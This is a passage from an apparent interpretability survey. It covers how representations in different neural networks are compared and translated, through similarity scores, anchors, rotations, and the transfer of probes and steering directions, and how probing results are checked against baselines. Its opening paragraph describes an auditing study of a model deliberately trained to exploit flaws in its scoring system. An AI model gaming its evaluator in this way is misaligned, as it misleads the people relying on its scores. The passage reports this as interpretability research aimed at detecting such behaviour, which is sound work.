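Information could also come from the verbalizer's own weights. In an auditing exercise, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Part of its training data described those flaws in a fictitious Oxford study. Agents using a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause of the model's behavior without access to its training data, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study.

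However, the autoencoder began as a copy of the altered model, so it could have named the study from information in its own weights rather than in the activation. An autoencoder trained at a later layer didn't mention the scoring system, which suggests that the activation matters. A more direct control would feed activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 to the first autoencoder's verbalizer and check whether it still named the study.

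## Placing different models in one coordinate system

A second network can also serve as the outside structure. Comparing two networks requires no labels, only inputs that both can process. But two networks rarely represent the same information at the same coordinates, even when they share a design and differ only in their random starting weights. So researchers either compare how each network arranges the inputs or fit a map from one network's activations to the other's.

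### Scores that need no map

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares two tables of similarities. The researcher runs both networks on the same n inputs. In the first network's table, the entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the corresponding entry for the second network. After centering both tables so that every row and column averages zero, the score is

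CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ÷ √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. The score is 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other. Both tables have n rows and n columns, so the networks can have different widths. Rotating a network's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves the score unchanged.

A second score, mutual nearest neighbors, ignores how large the similarities are. Let N_A(i) and N_B(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in networks A and B. The score is the average share of neighbors in common:

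(1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| ÷ k.

Take k = 1 and the words "dog", "wolf", "car" and "truck". In network A, "dog" and "wolf" are each other's nearest neighbors, and so are "car" and "truck". Network B is the same except that the nearest neighbor of "truck" is "dog". Three of the four neighbors match, so the score is 0.75.

Neither score uses a map between the two networks, so neither can be used to check whether a particular map is right. Scrambling the map, for example, doesn't change CKA.

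### Are models becoming more alike?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge toward a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when trained on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Their evidence included similarity scores between vision and language models, which rose as the language models improved.

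*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that width alone raises CKA, so larger models can score higher even when they have nothing in common. When activations have more dimensions than there are inputs, the activations for any two unrelated inputs tend to be nearly perpendicular. Both models' similarity tables then have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike. For unrelated activations with d dimensions and n inputs, the expected CKA score grows roughly in proportion to d/n. The expected neighbor score by chance is k/(n − 1) for k neighbors, whatever the width, which is about 1% for ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs.

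Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 32-layer networks give 1,024.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network, so that a picture of a bridge might go with a caption about a frog. They applied the same shuffle to all of its layers, found the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeated the process many times. They then set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. For an actual best score s, the calibrated score is

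max(0, (s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)).

For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with accompanying text. Before calibration, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language models' capability ranking. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbor score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to very close pairs showed no similarity after calibration. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are near each other, but not on how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The result describes a trend between vision and language models, so it doesn't imply that two given models are dissimilar.

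*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on the size of their similarities, while the neighbor score covers only close pairs and ignores size. The paper therefore introduces a score that covers the whole set but ignores size. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For n inputs, each network's tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both trees. On the same 204 pairs, this score also survived calibration and generally rose with capability.

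You and colleagues then added distances to both scores by giving each shared link a weight,

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| ÷ c),

where D_A and D_B are the link's lengths in the two networks, after rescaling to a common unit. A smaller c makes the requirement stricter. With c = 0.1, a link that is about 10% longer in one network has a weight of 0.37. At that setting, the neighbor score kept 39% of its calibrated value and the tree score 35%. With c = 0.01, each kept less than 6%. The weights can only lower a score, so some loss was inevitable. The more informative result is that the rise with capability flattened as the requirement became stricter.

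The spanning tree is partly a local measure, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The tree score and the neighbor score therefore overlap by construction, which partly explains their correlation of 0.97 across the model pairs. The evidence that distances don't converge is stronger, because both studies found this. That finding also limits how well a rotation can be expected to map a vision model onto a language model, since a rotation preserves every distance.

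### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Similarity scores can't move anything from one network to another. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, proposed a simple way to do so. They choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each one. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two activations divided by the product of their lengths.) With m anchors, the relative representation of an activation x is

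r(x) = [cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₘ)].

Suppose two networks have activations with two numbers each, and the second network's space is the first one turned by 90 degrees and doubled in size:

| Input | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Anchor 3 | (4, 3) | (−6, 8) |
| New input | (3, 4) | (−8, 6) |

The new input's cosine similarities to the three anchors are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.96 in both networks, even though its coordinates in the two look unrelated. The similarities match because rotating and rescaling a space don't change its angles. A classifier trained on the first network's relative representations could therefore work on the second network's without retraining.

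Shifting the space does change the similarities. If every point in the first network moved one unit to the right, they would become 0.71, 1.00 and 0.97. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting the average activation first.

Moschella and colleagues tested the method on FastText and Word2Vec, two older collections of word vectors. They used 300 random anchors and about 20,000 words that appear in both collections. The average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in the relative ones. In the relative coordinates, a word's closest match in the other collection was usually the word itself.

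Random anchors can be redundant, and cosine similarity works poorly when activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, as they often do in transformers. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, addressed both problems. Each of their anchors is a weighted average of many inputs, with the same learned weights for every network. In place of cosine similarity they use

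(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the network's average activation and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary and vary together. Subtracting μ removes shifts, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ corrects for dimensions that one network stretches more than another.

In one test, Svendsen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize positive reviews from an English model's relative representations, then used it on a French model's. With random anchors and cosine similarity, the classifier scored 69 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. With the new method it scored 92, close to the 94 of a classifier trained directly on the French model's activations. They didn't use the French model when learning the anchor weights, but they needed the same inputs in both languages to build the anchors.

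### Steering a model without labeled examples

Anchors can also carry directions associated with behavior. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) studied ten of these, including refusal, toxicity and sentiment, in models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. In each source model, they subtracted the average activation for negative examples from the average for positive ones. For refusal, the positive examples were harmful requests and the negative ones were harmless.

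Their anchors were 300 prompts from existing benchmarks. Let Â be a matrix with one row for each anchor's activation, centered and scaled to length one. For a source model's direction v, also scaled to length one, the product Âv lists its similarities to the anchors. They averaged these lists over the source models to get a shared direction c. For a new model with its own anchor matrix Â′, the direction to use is

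v′ = Â′ᵀc,

which is a sum of the new model's anchor activations, each weighted by its entry in c. Computing it requires running the new model only on the anchors.

With Mistral as the new model, Kim and Han found that steering toward refusal gave a higher refusal rate than steering away from it. The difference was 22 percentage points on prompts like those used to make the direction, and 43 and 46 points on two other benchmarks. Random directions had little effect. They also trained classifiers on the source models and tested them on a held-out model. Averaged over every family except Gemma, these classifiers ranked a positive example above a negative one 95% of the time. Some of that success may come from differences between datasets, because the toxicity test, for example, pairs toxic comments with news articles. On the emotion test, where both kinds of example come from one dataset, the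 figure was 77%.

In the shared coordinates, the average cosine similarity between directions was 0.79 among the four families other than Gemma, but only 0.19 between Gemma and those four. When Gemma was the new model, a classifier choosing among the ten behaviors was right 16% of the time, not far above the 10% expected by chance. Kim and Han also chose each model's layer to maximize the cosine similarity across models, which raises the 0.79. Choosing layers this way seems to have required labeled examples from the new model after all, and in ordinary use someone would have to choose without them.

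### Learning a shared dictionary

A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns its shared coordinates instead of using anchors. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads two models' activations on the same text, produces one list of feature values, and rebuilds each model's activation using a separate set of directions. If a feature's direction has almost no length in one model, researchers infer that only the other model has the feature. In 2025 Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty can produce this pattern even when both models represent the concept. The penalty grows with the length of every direction, so training can shrink one of them to nothing. Training can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. Keeping only the strongest features in each batch, instead of applying the penalty,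 reduced both errors. Universal sparse autoencoders are biased toward shared features instead, because they are trained to rebuild every model's activations from an encoding of just one model's.

### Rotations and unconstrained linear maps

Anchors convert both networks to a third set of coordinates. In Maiorca (2026), *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, the alternative is direct translation, which maps one network's activations straight into the other's space. The researcher collects matched pairs of points, such as the activations for the same word in both networks, and centers each set. Writing a_t and b_t for a matched pair, the rotation R, also called a Procrustes map, minimizes

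Σ ‖Ra_t − b_t‖².

To find the rotation R, we put the points from the two spaces in the rows of matrices A and B and compute BᵀA. Singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, BᵀA = USVᵀ. Leaving out the stretch S gives R = UVᵀ, which may also include a reflection. When one space has more dimensions than the other, R rotates only the part that the two can share.

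An unconstrained linear map can also stretch and shear. Researchers usually fit it as they would a probe, using ridge regression to predict the second network's activations.

Suppose two words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one network and (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) in the other. The angle between them is 90 degrees in the first network and about 37 degrees in the second. A linear map can fit both pairs perfectly, but no rotation can, because rotations don't change angles. With fewer words than dimensions, a linear map can fit almost any arrangement, just as a probe can fit random labels. A rotation fits well only if both networks already arrange the words in nearly the same shape, so a good fit with a rotation is stronger evidence that the networks are similar than a good fit with an unrestricted linear map.

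### Separate rules for probes and steering directions

The same direction can serve as both a probe and a steering direction in one model, but moving it to another model takes a different rule for each use. Suppose an activation (x₁, x₂) in model A corresponds to (10x₁, x₂) in model B.

Steering A by (1, 1) adds 1 to each number. To have the same effect in B, the researcher must add (10, 1). But a probe that computes x₁ + x₂ has weights (1, 1) in A and (0.1, 1) in B. Using (10, 1) as the probe's weights in B would give 100x₁ + x₂, which depends almost entirely on the first number.

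Let M be the linear map from A to B and N the map from B back to A. A steering direction δ in A becomes Mδ in B, and a probe w on A becomes Nᵀw on B. For a rotation between spaces of equal size, N is the transpose of M, so both rules multiply by M.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the rules on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted maps between each pair of models on 12,800 texts unrelated to the two concepts they studied, truthfulness and sentiment. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. A transferred steering direction, which is the difference between the average activations for the two classes, had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own. The choice of rule mattered most for Gemma. Probes moved into Gemma by the steering rule kept at most 17% of the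 performance of Gemma's own probe. Gemma's steering direction for truthfulness had no useful effect in Llama and Qwen when moved by the probe rule, but had 62% and 69% of the effect of their own directions when moved by the steering rule.

As a check, they also moved probes with a rotation. In ten of twelve cases, the rotation worked about as well as the probe rule with a linear map. The two exceptions were sentiment probes moved into Gemma, so a rotation isn't always enough. They didn't test steering with the rotation.

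Probes may seem to transfer better than steering directions partly because a probe's score has a ceiling. On a measure without a ceiling, the probe's share was higher than the steering direction's in nine of the twelve cases rather than eleven. The maps also fit texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which could explain some of the lost steering effect.

Gemma's difference of averages is unusual even within Gemma. For truthfulness, it ranks a true answer above a false one only 60% of the time, yet adding it still steers the model. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that most of its length lies along directions that don't carry the concept. Something similar may explain why Gemma was the exception in Kim and Han's study, which also used differences of averages, but with the older Gemma 2.

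### One rotation for words it was not fitted to

The word directions of the Jacobian lens serve as both probes and steering directions. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether a rotation could map one model's directions onto another's. The directions are derived from how activations affect later output, so the study tests whether models use their activations in similar ways, as well as whether those activations contain similar information.

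They began with CKA. They computed directions for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families, ranging from 160 million to 32 billion parameters, and compared only models from different families. To avoid both problems that Gröger and colleagues had identified, they used a debiased form of CKA, which corrects for width, and compared layers at the same relative depth instead of searching for the best match.

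The average score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of the way through the network. These are the late-layer results with their controls:

| What is compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Word directions | 0.78 |
| Word directions, after removing what word co-occurrence predicts | 0.72 |
| The models' static output vectors for the same words | 0.64 |
| Word directions, with all layers reset to random weights | 0.57 |
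| Word directions, after removing what the output vectors predict | 0.54 |
| Word directions, with the words shuffled | 0.002 |

The shuffled score shows that the agreement isn't due to chance. The static output vectors are a stricter comparison, because each word direction starts from the word's output vector. Models already arrange these vectors similarly, with a score of 0.64, and the layers raise it to 0.78. Resetting the layers still leaves a score of 0.57, because the residual stream bypasses them and the word directions stay close to the output vectors. The score of 0.54 measures similarity that the output vectors can't explain, so it is separate evidence that the layers contribute.

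Next, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. No test word shared a stem with a word in the fit, so fitting on "runner" could not improve the result on "running". They did this for 56 combinations of a source model and a receiver, the model they steered with the transferred vector. The two models always came from different families.

They judged the result mainly by its effects on other words. Steering a model toward "dog" should make "puppy" more likely and "carburetor" less likely. For each test word, they measured how the rotated direction changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words, then compared those changes with the ones produced by the receiver's own direction. In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for the best linear map. In middle layers, it was 0.78 and 0.85. Rotations fitted on shuffled pairs of words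 scored zero or below.

The headline figure, that a rotation recovers 92% of what the best linear map transfers, is the ratio of these correlations. On a simpler measure, whether the receiver's top prediction became the intended word, the rotation did at least as well as the linear map. In the middle layers it succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the linear map and 98.2% for the receiver's own direction.

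The advantage of word directions over static output vectors depends on depth. A linear map between the output vectors had a correlation of 0.68 in both middle and late layers, not far below the rotation's. A quarter to a third of the way through the network, its correlation fell below 0.5, while linear maps between word directions stayed at about 0.85. The comparison is inexact because each method was scored against the receiver's own vector of the same kind.

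Ordinary activations also transferred well by rotation, with a correlation of 0.81. When the researchers steered two models from different families, each with its own word directions, the side effects correlated at only about 0.45 to 0.5, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for activation vectors. So a rotated direction behaves much like one of the receiving model's own, but the two models still respond differently when steered toward the same word.

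A rotation fitted on words can also transfer more complex traits between models. Murphy and Brostow computed directions for seven personality traits from the activations of chat models and transferred them using a rotation fitted only on single words. On average, the transferred directions had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions (confidence interval 38% to 78%).

### Why a rotation might be enough

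Some changes to a network's coordinates leave its output the same. If stretching were one of them, the angles between directions would be arbitrary, and there would be no reason to expect a rotation to map one model's coordinates onto another's. Murphy and Brostow point out that, in the models they study, normalization prevents stretching from leaving the output unchanged.

Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the activation to a fixed length. If that length is one, the activations (1, 0) and (1, 1) become (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). If someone doubles the first coordinate before this step and has the next layer halve it, the activations start as (2, 0) and (2, 1), become (1, 0) and (0.89, 0.45) after normalization, and end as (0.5, 0) and (0.45, 0.45) after halving. The first result is half its original size and the second is about 63%, so no single scale factor restores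 both. In general, the next layer can undo only a rotation or a rescaling of the whole space.

This fixes the angles within each model, but the angles can still differ between models. The word directions of two models differ only by a rotation and an overall scale exactly when their tables of dot products are proportional, which is also when CKA on those tables equals 1. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models learn similar tables because they learn about the same world, but they leave this to future work.

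They also trained small vision models with normalization replaced by another function, and the rotation did as well relative to the linear map as before. The replacement function also allows no stretching, so the experiment can't show whether normalization matters. Between language models, the linear map improves on the rotation mostly by rescaling each axis separately. Adjusting each model for its own covariance before the rotation, as Svendsen and colleagues do with anchors, raised the correlations from 0.72 to 0.77 and from 0.78 to 0.84.

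### From language models into vision models

Qwen3-VL is a model that answers questions about images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1 8B, which processes only text. They rotated it into the activation space of Qwen3-VL's image encoder and added it to the activations for a photo of a dog. Qwen3-VL then answered "elephant".

This worked 87% of the time across 24 pairs of objects and four source models. Qwen3-VL's own direction worked 99% of the time, and rotated GloVe vectors, which come only from word co-occurrence, worked 51% of the time. When the image contained two dogs and the researchers changed only one half, the model named the new object only in that half in 92% of tests.

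To test whether the direction just pushes the model to say a word regardless of the image, the researchers applied it to unrelated photos, gray images and blank inputs. The model named the new object 38%, 26% and 32% of the time, respectively. These images contained neither object, so some of the effect doesn't depend on the picture. But the steered model also answered questions that didn't name the object, such as whether it had wheels, and 74% of its answers matched those for a real image of the new object, compared with 6% without steering.

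In the image generator SDXL, rotated directions replaced the object named in the prompt in 55% of images, compared with 66% for the best linear map and 89% for SDXL's own vectors. On another 229 types of object, the success rate fell to 26% for the rotation and 32% for the linear map.

Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from images paired with text, which could explain why language directions work in them. Murphy and Brostow therefore studied 19 image classifiers that had learned only to assign a numbered category to each photo. They treated each category as a word, fitted a rotation on just under 600 category names, and tested it on 120 others. They left close relatives of the test categories out of the fit.

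Steering worked in both directions for all 437 pairings of a classifier and a language model. A direction rotated from a language model into a classifier multiplied the odds of the intended category by about 20 relative to the other categories. The rotation achieved about 85% of the linear map's effect, but only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, measured in log odds. From classifier to language model, it achieved 20% of the effect of the language model's own direction. The rotation's similarity to the linear map is also less impressive here than between language models, because with so few categories the best-performing linear map used a strong penalty, and a heavily penalized linear map approaches a multiple of BᵀA, the matrix used to compute the rotation.

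About two-thirds of the increase also went to related categories, so a direction for one breed of dog raised the scores of other breeds. After subtracting this shared part, the intended category scored higher than its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. The classifiers were not trained on text, but people chose the categories from WordNet, a database of English words, so some of the structure of language may have reached the classifiers through the labels.

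The method failed for DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision models that learn from images without labels. Murphy and Brostow added a simple linear classifier to 14 of these models and compared the resulting directions with those of the language models. The neighbor score was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 they got after resetting the vision models' layers to random weights. The vision models' activations did resemble those of the language models, with a score of 0.215. So two models can represent the same things in similar ways but use those representations differently to produce an output.

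Learning without labels can't be the whole explanation, because the method worked for V-JEPA 2, a video model that learned by predicting hidden parts of videos. Its directions for actions such as pushing an object matched those of two label-trained video models as closely as those two models matched each other, and a rotation fitted on 139 actions steered 35 others in both directions. However, this test compared video models with each other, not with language models. V-JEPA 2 also came with a classifier with four attention layers, whereas the DINO models' classifiers had a single linear layer. Adding the same kind of classifier to a DINO model would show whether the difference comes from the classifier or from the vision model beneath it.

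## Comparing a fit with what chance and the input alone would give

If a probe predicts a quantity with an R² of 0.6, the network may have computed that quantity, or most of it may already have been predictable from the input. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone, so they rerun the method with something removed. They can break the link between labels and activations, use an untrained network, or leave out the network and predict the quantity from simple features of the input.

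### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest baseline keeps the activations and shuffles the labels. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models assigned one of three labels to the evidence a model had received, and were right 69% to 91% of the time. With shuffled labels their accuracy averaged 33%, which is chance. A higher figure would have revealed a fault in the procedure, such as test examples leaking into the training data. But passing this test is weak evidence that the map is real, because no probe can predict the labels of new examples when every example gets its own random label. Even a probe flexible enough to compute the real labels itself, rather than read them from the activations, will pass.

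Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a baseline for detecting such probes. They tested how well probes read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. A probe can memorize these tags and apply them to new sentences that contain the same words. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

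| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but it could also memorize most of the random list, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

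If that explanation is right, selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, which is the main objection to the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task optimally. The table returns the tag a word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. Any activation that clearly identifies the word therefore makes the control task easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem when selectivity ranked the paper's own method last but its other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper traced the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. The activations can also be responsible, so low selectivity shows that memorizing would have been easy but doesn't show that the probe memorized.

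High selectivity is also easy to overrate, because control tasks test the probe's capacity to memorize and can't show that the network contributed anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that still teaches control tasks as a standard baseline, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But a probe given only the last three letters of each word would be selective too, since endings like "-ing" and "-ly" help predict parts of speech much more than random tags.

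### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has the same architecture and receives the same tokens as the trained one, so it shows how well a method scores when the network has learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomized the networks in several ways. In one version they redrew every weight matrix with its original mean and variance, in another they did the same but kept the embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token), and in a third they used Pythia's weights from before training. They fitted an autoencoder to each network, then had Llama 3.1 70B describe each feature and use the description to judge which tokens activate the feature.

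In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized networks overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each occurrence of a token, such as "dog", a new random vector. When a token keeps the same vector, a randomized network still preserves information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on one word, and the description of that feature will be correct.

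The range of tokens that activated a feature did differ between the trained and randomized networks. In trained networks it grew from layer to layer, while in randomized ones most features kept responding to one token or a few. The score for descriptions did not reflect this difference because an accurate description scores well however simple the feature is. In smaller models, the ordinary scores distinguished trained from randomized networks better.

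An untrained network is a poor control for claims about what kind of training matters. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recorded brain responses to language, uses networks with random weights only to test whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout. To study the effect of content, it compares networks trained the same way on either short stories or computer code.

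### The dead-salmon test

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers often make similar mistakes and proposes a general test.

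The researcher chooses a score T and builds B null models, for example by randomizing the network's weights B times. They then run the entire method on each one, including any fitting. If T_obs is the real network's score, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models with T ≥ T_obs) ÷ (B + 1).

Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the real network, and four of 100 null models reach 80% or more. Then p = (4 + 1) ÷ (100 + 1), or about 0.05. If none reach it, p = 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 null models. Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of null models, B. With 20 null models, p can already fall below 0.05.

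The paper compared BERT with 100 randomized copies on three probing tasks. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of movie reviews far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomized copies. This is probably because averaging a random network's activations over a review still preserves a rough record of its words, and words such as "awful" reveal sentiment. BERT's advantage over the copies grew in later layers, and it may well represent sentiment in a richer way, but a probe of this kind, fitted to 1,000 sentences, can't establish that it does.

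For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places around the world from their names, using Pythia-160M. The null models kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in the layers above, so comparing against them shows what the trained layers add. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained network's final layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. That number is large partly because the null scores varied little. Neither it nor a p-value measures how much the trained network adds, so the difference in R² should also be reported.

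The test corrects for a search over layers only if the researcher builds the search into it. With 12 layers and a Bonferroni correction, a layer is significant only if its p is at most 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.004, which requires at least 239 null models. Letting T be the best score over all layers, in both the real network and each null model, requires fewer null models. Gröger and colleagues did this when calibrating similarity scores.

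### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A score that beats a random network's may still be no better than one from a simple reading of the input. The comparison also doesn't show how high the score could have been. *How High Is 0.6?* addresses both problems by placing each score between two reference points.

Let T be the quantity that the probe predicts, I the full input, and O some simple part or description of it that the researcher names in advance. The floor is the highest R² that anyone could reach from O:

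floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] ÷ Var(T).

The fraction is the share of T's variance that remains, on average, for someone who knows O. Replacing O with I gives the ceiling. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (R² − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

The paper first used a task where both reference points could be calculated exactly. Small transformers had to combine several studies of the same effect. They were given each study's estimate and sampling variance, but not how much the true effect varied between studies, which they had to infer from the scatter of the estimates. The probe predicted the logarithm of the total weight the studies should get, which depends on both kinds of variation. The floor was the fit obtainable from the sampling variances alone.

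When the researchers moved to data in which sampling noise dominated, the probe's score fell sharply:

| Data | Probe's R² | Floor | Ceiling | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.63 ÷ 0.81 = 78% |
| Mostly sampling noise | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.31 ÷ 0.38 = 82% |

The representation is equally good, but the score is lower because the data are less informative. Most of the headroom was lost because the ceiling fell, since noisy studies contain little information about the hidden variation. Headroom can also vanish because the floor rises, when the target barely depends on the hidden quantity. In either case, a raw score cannot show whether the network inferred that quantity.

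The network's prediction error was at first within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator that knows the hidden variation, but on the noisier data it rose to more than twice the ideal estimator's error. A network can recover most of the headroom and still perform poorly.

Different raw scores can also reflect similar results. In scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, a probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probe recovered 57% of the headroom in one case and 52% in the other.

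### Four published claims, scored again

*How High Is 0.6?* then computed floors for four well-known claims about language models and Othello-GPT. For text, the simple features were counts of short letter sequences, plus counts of words and word pairs for everything except place names. For Othello, the features were which player had placed a disc on each square and when, ignoring flips. The scores for places are R² and the rest are accuracies. Where a row gives two probe scores, they come from different models or attributes.

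| What the probe reads | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 and 0.91 | 70% and 77% |
| Location of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 and 0.86 | 63% and 75% |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 | −17% and 4% |
| Othello board as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello board as mine, yours or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
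| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| A user's age, gender, education and economic status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 | Too little headroom to judge |

Gurnee and Tegmark's claim about geography held for the world and the US, though spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw scores. It didn't hold for New York City, where names often contain a borough or a number. Their own probes had done only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of the fit. For places worldwide, spelling alone also scores well above the 0.38 that Pythia's randomized layers reached on the same collection of places. The two studies split the data differently, but random layers seem to have been easier to beat than spelling.

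The Othello claim held in the "mine" and "yours" encoding. In the black and white encoding, a nonlinear probe recovered 45% of the headroom, which is an underestimate because the probe was trained on fewer positions than the original one.

Marks and Tegmark claimed that language models represent the truth of a statement along one direction. In a dataset of number comparisons, wording alone predicted truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe's success there means little. Transfer to a different kind of statement is much better evidence, because wording patterns learned from number comparisons don't help with judging Spanish translations. But in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a probe fitted only to plain statements about cities was right 37% of the time on negated ones, worse than guessing. A probe fitted to both plain and negated statements about cities judged negated translations with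 99% accuracy. The claim therefore holds for directions fitted to both kinds of statement, but not for every direction that separates true from false in one dataset.

The evidence doesn't show whether probes for user demographics detect more than the words of a conversation already reveal. Chen and colleagues used conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or status, and the models made these attributes obvious in what they wrote. A word counter did about as well as the probes. When the researchers fitted the word counter to conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama 2, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Testing the probes in the same way would leave them some room to outperform the word counter.

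All these shares are approximate. Nobody knows the ceiling for the language tasks, so the paper set it to one, which makes the shares too low. But a better predictor using only the text would raise the floors, and leaving it out makes the shares too high. The result also depends on which features count as simple. In Othello, the linear probe for black and white recovered 33% of the headroom above a floor based only on the move number and the square, but it fell below the floor once the features included who had placed each disc. A researcher who chose the features after seeing the scores could therefore place the probe above or below the floor.

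### Nulls that test the wrong thing

A useful null model lacks the claimed structure but keeps everything else that could produce a high score. Shuffling often removes some of those other things too. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, ran into this problem with small networks that solve differential equations. Each network takes a position and a time and returns the solution at that point. The outside structure was a set of physical fields, such as the steepness of the solution, which the researchers computed without the network.

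Shuffling a field's values across the grid turns a smooth surface into noise, which a smooth function cannot fit. The fit for every field in the study was therefore better than the fits for its shuffled versions, by more than five standard deviations. But networks with random weights also compute smooth functions of position and time, so passing this test shows only that the field is smooth.

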